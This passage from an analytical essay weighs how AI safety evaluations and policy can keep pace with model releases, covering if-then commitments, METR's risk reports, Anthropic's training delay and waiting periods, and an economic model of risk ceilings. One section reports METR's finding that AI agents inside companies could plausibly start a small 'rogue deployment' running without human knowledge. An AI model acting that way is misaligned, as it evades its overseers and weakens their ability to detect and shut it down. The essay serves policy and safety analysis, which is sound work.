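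In late 2026 AI was still of limited use for some of this work, as METR found with its evaluation-design task. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, an optimist, admitted in January that his field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet superhuman. David Africa, in notes on how companies automate safety research, expects competition between developers to rely on a belief that they can solve alignment problems even if they identify them late. Leaving research to future AI is sensible if that belief is right, but if it's wrong, developers may find out only after they have released the model.

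### Dated decisions or lasting knowledge

Researchers disagree most about whether to target particular decisions or build knowledge that will inform many decisions. People who favour targeting particular ones can point to OpenAI's Astra, where tests that arrived in time led to stronger safeguards, and to how quickly general findings about AI go out of date. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, a 2026 post about problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, argues against assuming that research is the answer if time is short. Pausing development, or first building AI assistants to help with the problems, might do more.

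People who favour lasting knowledge reply that work done for a deadline can answer only the questions that existing methods can handle. Apollo could have reached a conclusion about Opus 4.6 only if somebody had already developed a better test, probably without knowing which model it would be used on. Gietelink Oldenziel goes further and argues that if AI will soon take over routine research, people should work on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

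The choice between quick tests and a general method depends partly on how many releases the method will serve. Suppose a team can spend 18 months either building six quick tests, each worth 4 units to one release, or developing a general method worth 2 units to every release after it is ready. The tests are worth 24 units in total, so the method has to serve more than 12 releases to be worth more. At OpenAI's recent pace of a new version about every nine weeks, that would take just over two years from when the method is ready. If four companies release models at that pace and all use the method, it would take about six months. The method is the better choice if it stays valid for a long time or many companies use it, but a poor one if a new kind of model makes it useless within months.

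Researchers can look for evidence on each of these estimates. How long similar projects took to be ready is a better guide to lead time than anyone's plan. Written commitments show whether a company is likely to act on a result. Records of earlier methods show how long they lasted and how many organisations adopted them, and a few conversations may reveal whether someone else is already doing the work. It is harder to forecast when AI will be able to do the work, or whether people will be able to check the result.

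The estimates only need to be good enough to show which option is better. In the example of the quick test and the deeper technique, a researcher who puts the chance of the early date at 20 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should both choose the technique. If their estimates were 50 and 70 per cent, the first should choose the technique and the second the test, so it would be worth asking the company when it plans to decide.

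## Preparing work in advance, working faster and postponing decisions

When a project would finish too late to inform a decision, researchers can choose another project, but they may not have to. Someone may be able to do part of the work in advance, finish the other steps faster, or postpone the decision.

### Work done before anyone asks for it

The outside team in the invented example took 55 days and missed the June vote by five days. Suppose it had spent its time like this.

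| Step | Days | Possible before the model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a contract and get access | 15 | Yes |
| Build the test | 12 | Mostly |
| Run the test on the model | 20 | No |
| Check odd results and remove dangerous details | 8 | Only the rules on what to remove |

If the contract and the test had already been in place, the team would have needed 28 days and could have started as late as 23 May instead of 26 April. Agreeing beforehand on what to leave out of the report might have saved another three days. The team would still have needed the 20 days of testing, because testing requires the model.

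Standing access contracts let outside evaluators start on a new model the day it exists, because they already have a login and know the staff. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. People who spend months inside a company may come to share its assumptions, which would make them less independent, and a voluntary contract can end.

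An if-then commitment settles part of the decision in advance. It has the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place", where X is a dangerous ability and Y a safeguard. For example, OpenAI promised to pause development of any model that reached its "Critical" level. A committee that receives an alarming result then only has to decide whether the model can do X. Otherwise it would also have to decide what counts as alarming and what to do about it, with a launch date approaching and colleagues who want to keep it. The commitment also lets evaluators know long beforehand what they need to test for.

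These commitments can fail in a few ways. X may be hard to measure. Anthropic, for example, could not easily tell whether Claude Opus 4.5 was close to replacing a junior researcher. Y may not exist when a model reaches X. The commitment then requires the company to stop, and a company under pressure may prefer to rewrite it. The test results for X may also arrive late. METR concluded only in November 2026 that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

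In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested something similar for the whole industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two men want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. A shared commitment would at least remove the worry that a rival will ignore the threshold.

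### Drafts in the drawer

Kingdon's argument for having a proposal ready before the policy window opens is usually addressed to advocates. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post on AI policy, gives three American examples. After the attacks of September 2001, existing surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. After the 2020 SolarWinds hack, Congress drew on more than 80 recommendations that a cybersecurity commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The 2008 bank rescue, known as TARP, passed within days on terms the Treasury had largely drafted beforehand.

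The examples are less encouraging for outside advocates than they look, because all three proposals came from inside government, as the post acknowledges. Even after SolarWinds, the law requiring companies to report cyber incidents didn't pass until 2022. The post also starts from laws that passed, so it can't show how many finished drafts went unused. A proposal that is adopted because it is ready may also be a bad one. Some of the surveillance powers had failed to attract support earlier, perhaps for good reasons.

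TARP also shows that a plan made for a slightly different event may have to change. (The post seems to merge two documents, a Treasury memo from April 2008 and the three-page bill the department sent to Congress in September.) The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. Less than two weeks after the law passed, it announced that it would use much of the money to buy shares in the banks instead. It could do this because the final law defined very broadly what it could buy. If the law had been written narrowly around the original plan, officials would have had to go back to Congress during the panic.

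A draft written for one specific event is therefore worth writing only if that event is fairly likely. Suppose a bill on AI-assisted biological attacks would be worth 10 units after such an attack, and the chance of an attack in the next two years is 10 per cent. The draft then has an expected value of 1 unit. A protocol for getting records from an AI company after any serious incident might be worth only 4 units when used, but if the chance of such an incident is 50 per cent, its expected value is 2 units. The RECOVERY trial's protocol had the same advantage, because it did not depend on guessing the right drug.

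The post recommends keeping proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, circulating them early, and spending years getting to know the congressional staff who write bills. Building those relationships is expensive, and AI companies have a head start. There are more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, according to the post.

### Doing the remaining work faster

Medicine has the best evidence on what researchers lose by working faster. In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant study under a written protocol, judge the quality of each, and usually combine the results. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews of medical interventions* (Borah et al., 2017) examined 195 registered reviews and found that they took an average of 67 weeks to complete and publish. A rapid review takes from a few weeks to about six months because reviewers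 search fewer databases, skip older or smaller studies, or have one person do checks that normally need two.

*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much these shortcuts matter. The study took 2,512 finished reviews containing 16,088 studies, removed the studies each shortcut would have missed, and recalculated the results. Searching only PubMed, the main free database of medical papers, distorted the results least, but it still changed the estimated effect by at least 20 per cent in about one review in ten. Depending on the shortcut, between 6.5 and 38.6 per cent of results gained or lost statistical significance. The worst shortcut left 44.7 per cent of the analyses with no data. The errors were not consistently in one direction.

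Marshall and colleagues thought a PubMed-only search could be acceptable for urgent questions but not for clinical guidelines or regulatory decisions. Their simulation did not measure time and could not account for the mistakes hurried reviewers make in judging studies. A changed estimate also need not change a decision. Still, judging by their results, a careful rapid review seems far more useful for a decision six months away than a full review that arrives a year after the decision, though much depends on which shortcut the reviewers take.

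Published AI studies also already lag so far behind current models that even a literature review finished in ten weeks would mostly cover old models.

Automated evaluations shorten the time it takes to run tests. Once a suite is built, a company can run it overnight on every snapshot of a model, and outside evaluators with a ready suite can do useful work even in three days, which is how long the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. Automation saves much less time on designing a test or interpreting a strange result. It can also miss things, as Anthropic's transcript search missed the January 2026 intrusion.

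Publishing early, as METR did with its preliminary MirrorCode results, gives people something to use while the work continues. But people may act on a preliminary result and then resist correcting it, as happened in Guinea with the Ebola drug favipiravir. Researchers can reduce this risk by stating when they will publish the next update and what evidence would change their minds.

### Assessments on a calendar

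Outside evaluators can also assess companies over a fixed period instead of trying to keep up with releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with the companies on what private information it could disclose, and published a joint assessment on 19 May.

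METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to detect or shut down.

Unlike testing before each release, this schedule can cover models that only a company's staff use, as Anthropic's periodic risk reports can. A fixed period also gives evaluators time to prepare, and a company can't shorten it by bringing a launch forward.

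The drawback of preparing work in advance is that the evidence ages before it is used. METR's evidence was 64 days old when it published. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the second period ended on 16 December and the report took as long to write, it would appear on 18 February 2027. The day before, the latest published assessment of this kind would rest on evidence 338 days old. At METR's central estimate of a doubling every 131 days, the length of software task that the best models can manage would have grown by a factor of about six over those 338 days, compared with 1.4 over the 64 days before the first report was published. Software skill is only a rough guide to the danger METR was studying, but METR itself expected agents to become able to run substantially more robust rogue deployments within months.

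Assessments on a fixed schedule miss whatever happens between periods, which in this case included the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and several Claude models. One remedy is to add triggers to the schedule, so that a large jump in ability or a serious incident brings the next assessment forward. Amodei's proposed legislation would use triggers, requiring a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

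The pilot was also a weaker check on the companies than its access suggests. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. They could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was hard to defend and did not matter much to the conclusion. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

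### The delays of November 2026

Sometimes no amount of preparation or speed is enough, and the decision has to wait. Most AI companies say they can't postpone decisions alone. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One signatory wanted the tools built "before we need them", which would mean preparing in advance for postponement too.

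On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that Anthropic had adopted on its own, besides its pause on general releases until its misuse filters improved. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the work isn't good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

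The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a model with significantly greater capabilities can help improve its successors. He would let a qualified agency extend that wait. The aim is to stop a loop in which each model builds the next faster than people can follow. METR had recently found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

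*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of these delays from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on superintelligence using the same group's model.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
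|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The waits add up because they apply to every generation of AI models. If one model starts contributing late, the next arrives late and then has to wait as well. The total delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. Both sets of estimates assume that developers keep the waits in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Both also come from the same estimation model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

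The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

The time gained depends on what the safety work was for. Security and alignment work meant to be ready before the training run gained six weeks, because the decision date moved by that much. Work meant to be ready before the arrival of AI that could escape human control gained only 2 to 3 days.

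### Rivals and regulatory capture

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. But if the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets capabilities back by only a few days, Anthropic also loses only a few days of its technical lead. A delay with so little effect on capabilities may also add little safety. The commercial cost could still be higher, since customers may get the next product later.

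Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed the gap to competitive and investor pressure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, the six waits would total 84 days.

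The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. It favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's view as being that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, since a lead of 6 to 12 months would be enough for six months of work but far too short for ten years of it.

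David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, but businesses that build many small custom models can't. In September, Sacks had already told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability to an approval system. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

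Sacks's objection is strongest against audits and embedded evaluators, which cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. It is weaker against the waiting period, because a firm that adapts a small model for an insurance company is not advancing the frontier and would have nothing to wait for. But the waiting period would affect a start-up trying to overtake the leaders.

Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a voluntary delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the weeks of the delay on later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they were free to publish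 what they found. A law could too, but VandeHei and Allen point out that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The EU took 250 days to postpone its high-risk rules, even with a proposal already written.

### When extra time makes AI safer

Extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economist's model of this problem, Gan (2026) shows that much depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows.

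The model follows a company that divides its computing power between customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control under a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

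The risk at any moment is

Monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the advance over more months, but the total danger from advancing stays the same. The danger of running each model grows, because people run it for longer. A slower pace therefore makes AI safer only if S grows enough in the added time.

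Gan uses this to derive a minimum productivity for safety research. In his main scenario, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, even if development had stopped. That is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the productivity he assumes, and with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures). Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises, whatever rules it writes, if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

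Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because reaching it would leave no computing power for development. Under Gan's practical policy, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only 12.5 per cent of it, instead of 50, to keep to the original pace, and can put the rest into safety.

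| Lowest productivity the regulator has to allow for (assumed value = 1) | Result in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No rule can keep both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Learning for a year, then developing, keeps both. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services |
| 1 | Learning for 7.5 months is enough. Customers lose 4.1 per cent |

In the third row, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent if productivity really is 0.69, and 2 per cent if it is 1. At full speed, the risk is 75 per cent at the assumed productivity. The 13 per cent loss would also feel worse than it looks, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months.

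In the main scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it begins at the start, when the models are still fairly safe to run and most of the danger lies ahead. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start is just after month 9. This second case better fits Amodei's belief that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from.

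Some ways of slowing down can backfire. Gan tests a rule that lets capabilities research use only models from 21 months earlier, which is similar to Amodei's waiting period but much longer. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous to run. That figure does not apply to a wait of 14 or 90 days, but it is a reason to ask what people will do with a new model during the wait.

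All these numbers depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year's lead are judgements by the AI Futures Project. AI researchers in surveys put the risk far lower, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Using these lower estimates would not change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan scales the ceiling with the risk. Those two figures depend more on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. He derived this figure from the group's judgement that strict safety reviews would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, treating the reviews as a 12-month pause. Gan also assumes that the company obeys, that somebody can measure the monthly risk, and that early safety knowledge still works on much stronger models. If half of that knowledge is lost, the learn-first policy needs safety research to be more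 productive than he assumed.

At the assumed rate, six extra weeks of ordinary safety research before dangerous AI arrives would remove about 11 per cent of the later danger, and 2 to 3 days would remove less than 1 per cent. Anthropic's actual delay may remove more danger than the estimate for 2 to 3 days, because the company also moved people to security work. Better evidence about productivity would help regulators more than a longer delay of unknown value. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level, rather than below 0.69, could keep the same two promises at less than a third of the cost to customers.
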